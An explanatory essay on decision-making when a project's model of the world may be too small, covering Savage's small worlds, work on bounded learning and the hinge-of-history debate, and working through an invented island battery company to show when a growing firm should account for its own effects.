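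Suppose the cook values an omelette at one point per egg and would give up half a point to avoid washing a saucer. If p is the chance that the egg is rotten, the bowl has an expected utility of 6·(1 − p), the saucer 5.5 − p, and throwing the egg away 5. She should use the bowl if p is below 10 per cent, use the saucer if it is between 10 and 50 per cent, and throw the egg away if it is above 50 per cent.

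If she doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelette, Savage has her double the number of states to cover both answers. If a ruined omelette would leave her with another decision, she replaces "break it into the bowl" with several acts, such as breaking it into the bowl and having toast if that goes wrong. She can turn any series of decisions into a single choice of plan this way, but the number of plans grows extremely fast. Someone who checks each morning whether it is raining and then chooses between two activities has 62 situations to plan for over five days (two on the first day, four on the second, and so on). With two choices in each, she has 2⁶², or about 4.6 billion billion, plans to compare.

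Taken to its limit, the principle "Look before you leap" would require a person to choose one plan for the rest of her life that covers everything that could happen. Savage calls this extreme version "preposterous" because nobody could follow it, even to plan a picnic. He still builds his theory on the principle. He argues that crossing a bridge when you come to it means picking out a part of your life small enough that you can look before you leap within it. He cannot give complete rules for choosing that part and thinks the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience.

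### When a small world is faithful

Savage calls a person's whole situation the grand world. The person makes a small world from it by merging states that differ in ways she hopes don't matter. For example, if she thinks only about the one brown egg in a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state. In the world of the whole dozen, the same description covers 2,048 states, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven eggs.

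She also treats uncertain things as settled. In Savage's example, a man called Jones is choosing between a sedan and a convertible. He may think of having the convertible as a definite outcome, but how much he enjoys it will depend on whether he gets his holiday somewhere warm.

A small world is faithful (Savage's word is "microcosm") if it meets three conditions. Preferences within it must satisfy the seven postulates. Every event in it must have the same probability as in the grand world. And the utility of each consequence must match its expected utility in the grand world. Savage proved that the third condition follows from the first, which he found somewhat surprising. The second does not follow. It holds if, for any two consequences f and g and any small-world event B with some chance of happening,

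E(f − g | B) = E(f − g).

Here E is the average over the grand world, and the left side is the average over only the cases where B happens. The average gap in value between two consequences must therefore be the same whatever happens in the small world.

Suppose a baker can pay $20,000 for a contract that gives her a second shop if the council allows Sunday trading, and nothing if it doesn't. She thinks the two decisions are equally likely. A large chain may also come to town, but only if it can open on Sundays.

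| Grand-world state | Chance | What a second shop would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday trading, and the chain comes | 30% | −$50,000 |
| Sunday trading, and the chain stays away | 20% | $100,000 |
| No Sunday trading, and the chain stays away | 50% | $100,000 |

If the baker merges the first two states, her table contains only "Sunday trading" and "no Sunday trading". She values a second shop at its overall average of $55,000, so a half chance of it is worth $27,500. She buys the contract and expects to gain $7,500. But she gets the shop only if the council allows Sunday trading, and in that case it is worth $10,000 on average. A half chance of that is worth $5,000, so she should expect to lose $15,000. If she kept the two states separate, she would see this loss and prefer not to buy the contract.

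The contract fails Savage's condition because the gap between having the shop and not having it is $55,000 overall but $10,000 under Sunday trading. To get the right answer from the merged table, the baker would have to pretend that Sunday trading had a 1 in 11 chance of happening. Her preferences could satisfy all the postulates and still reflect that false probability, so checking them for consistency would not reveal the mistake.

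An ordinary lottery meets the condition, because a car is worth the same to the winner whichever number is drawn. Savage admitted that outside such cases nobody can verify the condition without taking the grand world much too seriously. He thought people were unlikely to be fooled in practice, but called the lack of a usable test "ground for caution". He also showed that if a small world satisfies the postulates, it is enough to check the condition for one pair of consequences that differ in value. The baker could have asked whether a second shop would be worth as much to her with Sunday trading as without it.

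### Binmore and Shafer on consistency

Binmore argues that Savage limited his theory to small worlds because its postulates demand only consistency, and a person can check that her judgements are consistent only if she can examine every contingency beforehand. Suppose a founder gives her new shop a 50 per cent chance of success. She also plans a trial stall, which she thinks has a 60 per cent chance of going well. After a good trial she would put the shop's chance at 80 per cent, and after a bad one at 30 per cent. These figures conflict, because her estimates for the trial imply that the shop's overall chance is 60 per cent (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6), not 50.

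On Binmore's reading of Savage, the founder should ask what her gut feeling would be after every possible course of events, then adjust her answers until they are consistent with one another. Savage did something similar when the economist Maurice Allais showed him that some of his choices were inconsistent. Once she has finished, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence) only saves her from remembering all her answers.

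She can't do this for an event that has never occurred to her. If such an event happens, as when the credit crunch of 2007–8 surprised many bankers, Binmore thinks she would be foolish not to think again. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a gambler who feels lucky today can satisfy every one of Savage's postulates. Physicists use both relativity and quantum theory because each predicts well in its own area, even though the two conflict where they overlap.

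The statistician Glenn Shafer questioned the theory more deeply in a 1986 article on Savage's book. He argued that people generally construct their preferences as they deliberate, rather than starting with a full set, and that choosing a small world is part of this construction. If he is right, there may be no grand-world answer for a small world to match, and we can judge only how carefully the person deciding built the small world.

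### A rough model and a search for a better one

A Bayesian can accept much of this and still reply that a rough model may be the best one available. Binmore himself allows that Bayesian decision theory is arguably as good a modelling tool as any, but he rejects the claim that it is the only rational way to decide everything. In *The Bounded Bayesian*, Laskey (2013) works out when someone with rough models can expect to improve on them.

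Laskey imagines a forecaster who would ideally combine many models, giving more weight to those that had predicted well, but who can handle only two at a time. In each period she forecasts with her current model and picks another to compare it with. For each model, she calculates how probable it made everything that has happened so far and multiplies this by how plausible she found the model at the start. She keeps whichever scores higher.

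For example, suppose her current model gives a 50 per cent chance of rain every day, the alternative gives 70 per cent, and it rains on seven days out of ten. That record is about 2.3 times as probable under the alternative, so she switches unless she initially thought the current model was more than 2.3 times as plausible as the alternative.

Laskey proves that if one of the models is correct and the forecaster keeps returning to all of them, her forecasts eventually match those of the correct one. But the proof requires her to remember all the past data. If she judges each pair of models only on a fresh trial period, she will sometimes drop the correct model by chance. When the 70 per cent model is right and both seemed equally plausible at first, the wrong one comes out ahead in about 35 per cent of ten-day trials and about 2 per cent of hundred-day trials. Longer trials are more reliable,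 but they make her keep a bad model for longer.

If none of the models is correct, a forecaster with a full memory will generally settle on the one with the best average score. That model may still be poor, and searching among the models can't supply a possibility they all leave out. Events that are improbable under the chosen model will happen more often than predicted, which is a clue that the model is wrong. Laskey calls these events "anomalies".

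### Choosing what to ignore

In *Learning in a Small/Big World*, Leung (2026) borrows Savage's terms but uses them to compare a problem's complexity with the ability of the person facing it. In the model, one of N possible states is true, and the person has to guess which. In each period she makes a guess and then receives a clue, which is more likely in some states than in others. She never finds out whether she guessed correctly.

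A perfect Bayesian would eventually become certain of the answer. But Leung's learner has only M possible memory states, and each clue can only move her from one state to another. Her world is small when N/M is small.

Suppose a machine has three equally likely faults, and its engineer records which one she favours on a dial with three settings. Each clue is twice as likely to point to the true fault as to each of the others. She can give each fault one setting, always guess the fault the latest clue points to, and be right half the time. Or she can ignore the third fault and use all three settings for the other two. She then keeps the dial at one end when she favours the first fault and at the other end when she favours the second. Once the dial is at an end, she rarely moves it, even if a clue points the other way. She is right nearly 80 per cent of the time if the fault is one of those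 two, and never if it is the third. Overall she is right about 53 per cent of the time, so she does slightly better by ignoring a fault that is as likely as the others.

With better clues, she should consider all three. If each clue is five times as likely to point to the true fault, she is right 71 per cent of the time when she considers all three and 64 per cent when she ignores one. The two methods are equally good when each clue is three times as likely to point to the true fault.

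Leung proves that for a given problem, the best learner's shortfall from the Bayesian shrinks at least exponentially as M/N grows, and that once memory (M) is large enough, every nearly optimal method considers all the states. In big worlds, ignoring some states can be optimal. The best ones to ignore are unlikely, matter little, or are hard to tell apart from another state. Two people who ignore different states can disagree for ever about the same evidence. This can happen even if they started with the same beliefs and goals, provided one has more memory than the other.

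This result gives some support to people who run projects on simple models, but it assumes that the learner has the complete list of states from the start, which is not true in Savage's large worlds. Leung's learner designs her method with that list in view, so she knows what she is giving up. The physicist of 1937 did not have fission on the list at all, and so never judged it unlikely or unimportant.

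### The big world hypothesis

Machine learning researchers use "big world" in another sense. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) credits Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton with the idea that a learning system is typically much smaller than the world it learns about. It may therefore lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution, and should keep adjusting an approximate one. A delivery driver who can't memorise a whole city's traffic can similarly remember this week's roadworks and forget last month's.

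The hypothesis compares an agent's capacity with the complexity of its world, much as Leung does. Researchers have usually tested it by limiting an agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues instead treat the agent as part of the world, like a small program running inside a much larger computer, so the world is always bigger than the agent, however much the agent grows.

Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, which they call interactivity. It is the length of the shortest program that would produce the agent's future behaviour from nothing, minus the length of the shortest program that would produce it given the agent's past. An agent that repeats one action scores low because its behaviour is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores low, because its past doesn't help predict its future. Nobody can compute these lengths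 in general, so the researchers instead take the prediction errors of a predictor that has stopped learning and subtract those of one that continues to learn.

In Lewandowski and colleagues' main test, an agent received no information except its own previous actions. Deep linear networks, a simple type of neural network, sustained their interactivity and increased it when given more layers. Interactivity collapsed in networks with a common nonlinear component. The researchers also prove that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. This supports the hypothesis less than it may seem to, because an agent whose predictor has stopped learning scores zero by their practical measure. It also doesn't show whether continual learning is worthwhile in other tasks.

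None of these measures depends on how much an agent affects its surroundings, which is what matters in Constantin's sense of a big world.

### Combining the two questions

Constantin asks whether an actor's own effects matter, and Savage asks whether the actor can list what might happen. None of these authors combines the two questions, but doing so gives four cases.

| | The actor can list the possibilities | The actor cannot list the possibilities |
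|---|---|---|
| Its own effects are negligible | A casino bettor can work out the odds once and rely on them | A small startup can follow rules that have served many other firms, and limit what one surprise could cost it |
| Its own effects matter | A player in a chess endgame can work through the opponent's replies | A dominant actor in an unprecedented situation has to allow for effects it cannot list |

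A small startup can often leave unlisted events out of a comparison because they would affect its options about equally. Suppose its managers score expanding at 10 and waiting at 6 on the outcomes they have listed. They also allow a 5 per cent chance of something they haven't thought of, which would score −100 whichever option they chose. Expanding then scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, and waiting scores 0.7. Expanding would still score higher however bad the unlisted event was, as long as its probability and score were the same for both options.

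A dominant actor can't assume this, because many of the events missing from its list would be responses to what it does. If expanding raised the loss from the unlisted event to 200 points, expanding would score −0.5 and waiting would be better. The actor would need a good estimate of that loss, but it can't make one without a description of the event.

A dominant actor also has less to learn from. For example, a country thinking of spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet has no record like the one that thousands of earlier startups have left, because no other country has done this on a large scale. It could learn how the particles behave from a small trial. It would learn much less about how other countries would react to the full programme, because they may not bother to react to a trial.

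Chess players can still calculate in an endgame because the rules limit the opponent's replies. In politics and business, people who dislike what a dominant actor is doing can invent new replies, so the actor's own success may add to the possibilities it is trying to list.

### Signs that the model is failing

The clearest sign that a decision model leaves out something important is an outcome that nobody had listed. A team can notice this reliably only if it writes down the outcomes it expects in advance, because people easily persuade themselves afterwards that they half expected what happened. The team can also estimate how much is still missing. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found that the chance of the next event being of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If a firm has recorded 40 setbacks, 8 of which were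 the only one of their kind, the next has about a 20 per cent chance of being of a new kind. The estimate assumes that setbacks keep coming from the same sources, so it will probably be too low for a firm that has just entered a new country.

Anomalies can reveal a bad model even when the model included every possible outcome. If a manager gave each of 50 unrelated events a 10 per cent chance, about 5 should happen. If 12 happen, her probabilities are probably wrong, since 12 or more would happen only about once in 300 times if they were right.

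A model may also leave out the project's own effect on what it is forecasting, and one sign of this is that forecast errors grow with the project. Suppose the beekeeper always forecasts $12 a jar, which is the price without her own sales. Her forecast is less than 2 per cent too high when she brings 20 jars, but a third too high when she brings 300 and the price falls to $9. She should look at percentage errors, because errors in dollars tend to grow with any business, and check whether her forecasts are mostly too high or mostly too low.

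The forecasts may also have become worse because the world changed while the project was growing. A firm can check this by comparing branches in different places, as it would to see whether a market is filling up. If the forecasts have become worse only for the branches that grew, the firm's own growth is the more likely cause.

A manager can check for the baker's mistake before anything goes wrong by splitting one state in two and seeing whether the best act changes. She might divide "demand is high" into "demand is high and a rival opens nearby" and "demand is high and no rival opens", then estimate each part. If her original figure for high demand was a correct average of the two parts, the split can't change the best act. If the best act does change, the original figure or one of the new ones is wrong, and she should find out which before she acts.

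The new figures are not always better. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge an event more likely when someone lists its parts separately, so a manager who splits only the bad outcomes may alarm herself needlessly. She should check that the chances of the parts add up to the chance she gave the whole. She will also tend to think of splits she has already allowed for, so she could ask someone else to suggest some. A former employee of the chain might have told the baker that it opens only where it can trade on Sundays.

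## What to do when you are unsure how large you are

A project often has to decide whether to change course before any check gives a clear result. Suppose a company on an island manages batteries in people's homes. It charges them at night, when electricity is cheap, and sells the power in the evening. It supplies 1 per cent of the island's evening electricity, and this share doubles every six months.

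The company's software updates every battery at the same moment, so a faulty update could switch them all off. The grid operator keeps some spare capacity for sudden failures. A faulty update costs the company an evening's sales while it supplies less than that spare capacity, but could black out the island once it supplies more. The operator keeps the size of the spare capacity secret, and the company thinks it is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 12 per cent of supply.

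### Two ways to be wrong

The company can act as if it were small when it is large, or as if it were large when it is small. Call the loss from the first mistake L1 and the loss from the second L2, and let p be the probability that it is large. If it carries on as before, it should expect to lose p·L1. If it changes course, it should expect to lose (1 − p)·L2. Changing course is therefore better when

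p > L2/(L1 + L2).

Suppose a system that updates the batteries in separate groups would waste $1 million if the company turned out not to need it. Keeping the old system when the company is too large would cost an average of $19 million, mostly to the islanders. Switching then has the lower expected cost if the probability that the company is too large is above 1/20, or 5 per cent.

When the company's share reaches 4.4 per cent, there is a 5 per cent chance that it exceeds the spare capacity. The company should have the new system running by then, even though its best guess is that the danger starts at 8 per cent.

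This rule is easy to abuse. If a manager claims that a mistake could do a billion times as much harm as the precaution, the threshold falls to about one in a billion. Nobody can show that the probability is lower than that, so he could justify almost anything. An opposing colleague can imagine an equally enormous L2, such as a cure that the precaution would delay, and the decision then depends on who tells the more dramatic story.

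Worse outcomes are usually less likely. A blackout that ruined the island's economy might cost 100 times as much as an ordinary one, but if it is 10,000 times less likely, it adds only 1 per cent to the expected loss. The company can also base L1 on records of blackouts elsewhere, which other people can check.

L2 depends on what "acting as if large" involves. Suppose the managers decide that the island's future depends on them and that this entitles them to lie to the grid operator. If they are wrong about their importance, they have betrayed people for nothing. If that would be as bad as the blackout, L2 equals L1 and the threshold rises from 5 to 50 per cent.

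### Keeping the ordinary rules

Constantin values general rules partly because they keep L2 low, since someone who overrates her own importance but still behaves decently does little damage. The LessWrong moderator who featured her essay hesitated because of a related fear that readers who believed they were exceptional people at a decisive stage of AI development would drop ordinary morality without thinking it through. This seemed more dangerous than following ordinary rules in a situation that called for something subtler. The moderator also guessed that very careful reasoning would lead back to the ordinary rules even in extreme circumstances, but admitted having no succinct argument for this.

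One commenter pointed out that someone with five days to live still needs water, so gathering resources does not become pointless just because the end is near. Another noted that any long calculation, like a chess player's, has to end in a judgement based on general rules. So nobody can do without rules altogether, though a powerful person may still need different ones.

A reader who liked the essay worried about the opposite mistake. "Concentrate on your own work" can express healthy modesty, but it can also express the thoughtlessness that the philosopher Hannah Arendt saw in people who took part in terrible things without considering what they were doing. People can't tell from the advice alone whether they are being modest or thoughtless.

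These worries are easier to reconcile if we separate rules that protect other people, such as honesty and promise-keeping, from rules that only save effort, such as "ignore your effect on the price". A project that discovers it is large usually has reason to drop the effort-saving rules and follow the protective ones more strictly. The battery company, for instance, has more reason to be honest with the grid operator once its mistakes could cause a blackout. Some rules are of both kinds, such as open publication, which is convenient but is also something scientists owe each other, and Szilard had to ask his colleagues to suspend it.

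### Small corrections, as with orbits

A growing project can account for its effects gradually instead of going straight from ignoring them to calculating them all. Two readers of the essay compared the problem to plotting a satellite's path. An engineer first calculates the path as if the only force were the pull of a perfectly round Earth. She then adds smaller forces, such as the extra pull of the Earth's bulge at the equator, the drag of thin air and the pull of the Moon, until the remaining forces are too small to matter for her purpose.

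A seller can do the same. The beekeeper brought 400 jars when she ignored her effect on the price, which her sales lowered by a third. As a rough correction, she could cut the 400 by a third and bring 267. The best amount is 300, but she now loses only about 1.2 per cent of the best profit instead of 11 per cent. In that model, if her sales lower the price by a fraction s, cutting output by the same fraction reduces the loss from s² to s⁴. When s is 10 per cent, the loss falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, and she would gain almost nothing from a more exact calculation.

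One of the two readers added that how a force accumulates matters more than its size at any moment. Suppose an engineer's model makes each orbit a hundredth of a second too long. A low satellite completes about 5,500 orbits a year, so by the end of the year it is 55 seconds, or about 400 kilometres, from where she expects it.

Small effects can also add up if they act in the same direction. If something receives 10,000 pushes of a millimetre each in random directions, it typically ends up about 10 centimetres from where it started. If all the pushes are in the same direction, it ends up 10 metres away. A company might sign 50 contracts that each take a little business from the same small rival. No single contract looks important, but together they may ruin the rival. Before leaving out a small effect, a project should therefore ask whether that effect will keep acting in the same direction.

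### How likely is it that you are the exception?

One way to estimate p is to start with how often people in a similar position turn out to be exceptional. MacAskill (2020) does this in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* for Parfit's claim that humanity is passing through its most decisive period. He measures influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it, then asks how likely it is that we are among the most influential people who will ever live.

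In "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?", William MacAskill argues that you should begin by treating yourself as a random member of the whole population. If there will be 100 trillion people, your starting probability of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. To raise that to 10 per cent, you would need evidence about 10 million times as likely if you are among them as if you are not. A randomised trial that only just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a factor of about 3.

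The case for Parfit's claim relies on informal arguments. One is that new weapons make extinction unusually likely in this period. Another is that whoever controls the first superhuman AI could set civilisation's values permanently. MacAskill doubts that such arguments can be anywhere near strong enough.

He also calls the claim "fishy". If somebody deals a pack of cards in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled it. Likewise, if you seem to be living at the most important moment in history, you should suspect your reasoning. If 1 in 1,000 unexceptional people wrongly conclude that they are exceptional, someone whose initial chance of being exceptional was 1 in 100 million, and who reaches that conclusion, has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right.

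MacAskill's example of this bias is Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his neighbours because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The example is awkward because the ruler did go on to unite China.

His second argument is that people have become more influential over time, mainly because they know more. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and had few ways to improve the distant future. If knowledge keeps growing, later people should be able to spend money better than we can. They would also have more of it, since money invested at 5 per cent a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. This is an argument for a growth-focused strategy lasting centuries.

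Toby Ord, another philosopher, objected to the starting probability. He argued that earlier periods should get a higher probability for an event such as extinction, which can happen only once, because an early occurrence rules out any later one. If you know only that such an event has not happened in n periods, a standard rule gives it a chance of roughly 1/n in the next period. Ord counted lives instead of years, which makes the coming century about a twentieth of human history so far. That gives a chance of 2.5 or 5 per cent, depending on the version of the rule. MacAskill replies that the result depends heavily on what you count, and that nobody would use this method to estimate their chance of being the funniest person ever.

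In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) points out that MacAskill's figure assumes humanity survives for a very long time, but people often call this period decisive because humanity may not. The calculation should average the chance of being among the most influential people across possible population sizes, instead of using the average population size. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that only 8 billion people will live from now on, and a 90 per cent chance that 100 trillion will. The probability of being among the million most influential is then about 1 in 80,000. Using the average population would give 1 in 90 million.

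William Kiely had raised a similar point in an online discussion. MacAskill accepted it, but answered that only futures with huge populations matter to someone who cares about the distant future. Kiely replied that a future might be small because people failed to prevent a disaster, in which case their choices mattered enormously.

Mogensen also thinks the argument from growing knowledge rests on the wrong comparison. A donor has to choose today between spending and investing. If both have become more valuable at the same rate, the increase gives her no reason to wait.

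Buck Shlegeris argues in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* that most of the surprise in living at such a time comes from living so early. If the future is vast, being among the first 100 billion people is already extraordinary, and being in the most influential century as well is only about ten times as surprising as that. He adds that MacAskill's starting assumption also counts against investing for centuries, because that would give early investors exceptional power too. Holden Karnofsky similarly argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that "all possible views about humanity's future are wild".

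MacAskill has since changed his mind and thinks we are entering such a period. 80,000 Hours titled a section of a later interview with him "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history".

A company has an easier version of this problem, because it can look at other companies' histories. Suppose 2 per cent of firms with a 1 per cent share ever reach 20 per cent, and a year of steady doubling is ten times as common among those firms as among the rest. A firm that has just had such a year then has about a 17 per cent chance of reaching 20 per cent. If its threshold for preparing is a 5 per cent chance, it should prepare, although it will probably never become that large. In the discussion of *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the 2019 post that became his paper, MacAskill similarly agreed that someone who thinks it very unlikely that we live at such a time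 might still have reason to act as if we do.

### Starting early enough

The battery company also wants new rules for selling its electricity by the time it has a 20 per cent share, because by then it could lose a noticeable part of its profit by ignoring its effect on the price. Going from 1 to 20 per cent takes about 4.3 doublings, or 26 months. If the company needs 18 months to renegotiate its contracts and retrain its staff, it has to start in about 8 months. Its share will then be only 2.5 per cent, since 18 months is three doublings. In general, it should start when its share reaches

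(share at which it needs the new rules)/2^(preparation time/doubling time).

The date depends heavily on the growth rate. The company has less than 4 months before it must start if the share doubles every five months, but more than 16 months if it doubles every eight.

The new update system is more urgent. If it also takes 18 months, the company should have started about five months ago, when its share was 0.55 per cent (4.4/8). Its share will reach 4.4 per cent in less than 13 months.

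People tend to miss such dates because they underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series of numbers and asked them to continue each one by intuition. In one, a pollution index rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. At that rate it would reach about 22,000 after another five years. With series like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to answer with less than a tenth of the correct figure. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their estimates.

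The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009) found a related error in surveys of American households, in which most people underestimated the interest rate on a loan. The surveys asked people how much they would expect to repay in total for a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate this implied. Someone who repays $1,200 might say 20 per cent, but the rate is about 35 per cent, because she owes less after each payment. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households, though this does not prove that the error caused the borrowing.

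A manager at the battery company could easily make this mistake. Its share doubled from 0.5 to 1 per cent in the last six months, and if it keeps doubling at that rate, it will reach about 20 per cent in 26 months. If she instead expects it to gain half a point every six months, she will forecast only about 3 per cent by then and think the company has 19 years to prepare for a 20 per cent share. She would do better to count doublings, or to plot the share on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line.

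### Steps between growth and full calculation

The company is late with its update system, but it could slow its growth instead of stopping it. If its share doubled every nine months, it would reach 4.4 per cent in about 19 months, just after the new system was ready.

The project could also set a limit in advance. Suppose it grows at full speed until it reaches 4 per cent, which takes a year, and then stays there for the remaining six months. After 18 months it is the same size as if it had grown slowly, but it has sold about 28 per cent more electricity. However, the managers will have to stop expanding just when growth is bringing in the most money, and they may find reasons to raise the limit. They could make this harder by putting the limit in a contract with the grid operator now, before it restricts them.

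An outside reviewer can help because the managers have a motive to believe that the company is still small. MacAskill thinks people who want more action on the risk of human extinction may have the opposite bias and overrate the importance of their own era. The reviewer should have no stake in the answer. The company should also decide in advance what size will trigger each review, so that the managers can't postpone one during a busy year. A commenter on LessWrong noted that people with great power also get feedback from public outrage, business failures and lawsuits, but these usually come after the damage.

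Some rules are easiest to adopt while a project is small, because nobody yet has much to lose from them. The political movement whose members expected it to stay tiny could have agreed on how to treat people accused of wrongdoing before it had the power to ruin them.

A project's early rules may guard against the wrong danger once it has grown. One reader of the essay argued that the founders of the United States designed its institutions mainly to stop anyone from becoming too powerful by force, because they had seen that happen. Industrialisation later created other ways to become powerful. A project should therefore set a size at which it will review its rules as well as its growth.

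### One company through every check

The earlier checks can now be applied to the same company at shares of 1, 5 and 20 per cent. All the inputs are invented:

- The elasticity of demand for evening electricity is 0.5.
- Using the batteries more wears them out faster, so each extra unit of electricity costs the company a little more to supply.
- Batteries in homes can supply at most 40 per cent of the island's evening electricity.
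- A home brings in $300 a year after running costs. Signing one up costs $200 at first, and the cost rises in proportion as the room below the limit shrinks. Outside investors help the company keep doubling anyway.
- The company's licence ends in five years, and its equipment will then be worthless.
- Its largest rival cuts fees in 1 of 10 comparable towns that the company has not entered.
- Other battery companies use the same price forecast. They supply 6, 10 and 15 per cent of the evening electricity at the three dates.

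| Check | 1% share (now) | 5% share (month 14) | 20% share (month 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months for a new home to repay its cost, and months left on the licence | 8, with 60 left | 9, with 46 left | 16, with 34 left |
| Profit lost by ignoring its own effect on the price | 0.04% | 1% | 16% |
| Room left below the limit | 97.5% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Towns where the rival cuts fees after the company arrives | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
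| Combined share of companies using the same forecast | 7% | 15% | 35% |
| Chance that a faulty update could black out the island | 0 | 12.5% | 100% |
| How much too high its price forecast is if it leaves out its own sales | 2% | 11% | 67% |

The company already has a problem at 1 per cent, because other companies have the same forecast. Its own sales lower the price by about 2 per cent, but if all these companies sell in the same hour, they lower it by about 14 per cent. The company should start allowing for the others' sales now, which may only take a change to its forecast.

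At a size of 5 per cent, the company's chance of causing a blackout is well above the 5 per cent threshold, but the loss from ignoring its effect on the price is still only 1 per cent. A manager who watched only profits would see little reason to change. The rival's behaviour is also hard to interpret at this size, because a difference at least as large as 4 towns against 1 would appear about 15 per cent of the time even if the rival's fee cuts had nothing to do with the company. By 20 per cent, chance is a very poor explanation, because it would produce a difference as large as 9 against 1 only about once in 1,800 times.

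Growth is still worthwhile at 20 per cent, because a new home repays its cost in less than half the time left on the licence. The margin is smaller than it looks, since each new home also lowers the price the others earn. But the company can keep its growth-focused strategy for a while after it stops assuming that it is too small to affect the price.

This timetable would change with different inputs. If the elasticity were 2, for example, the company would lose little by ignoring its own effect on the price, so its new selling rules could wait. The update system still could not wait, because the danger of a blackout depends on the spare capacity, regardless of how buyers respond to the price.
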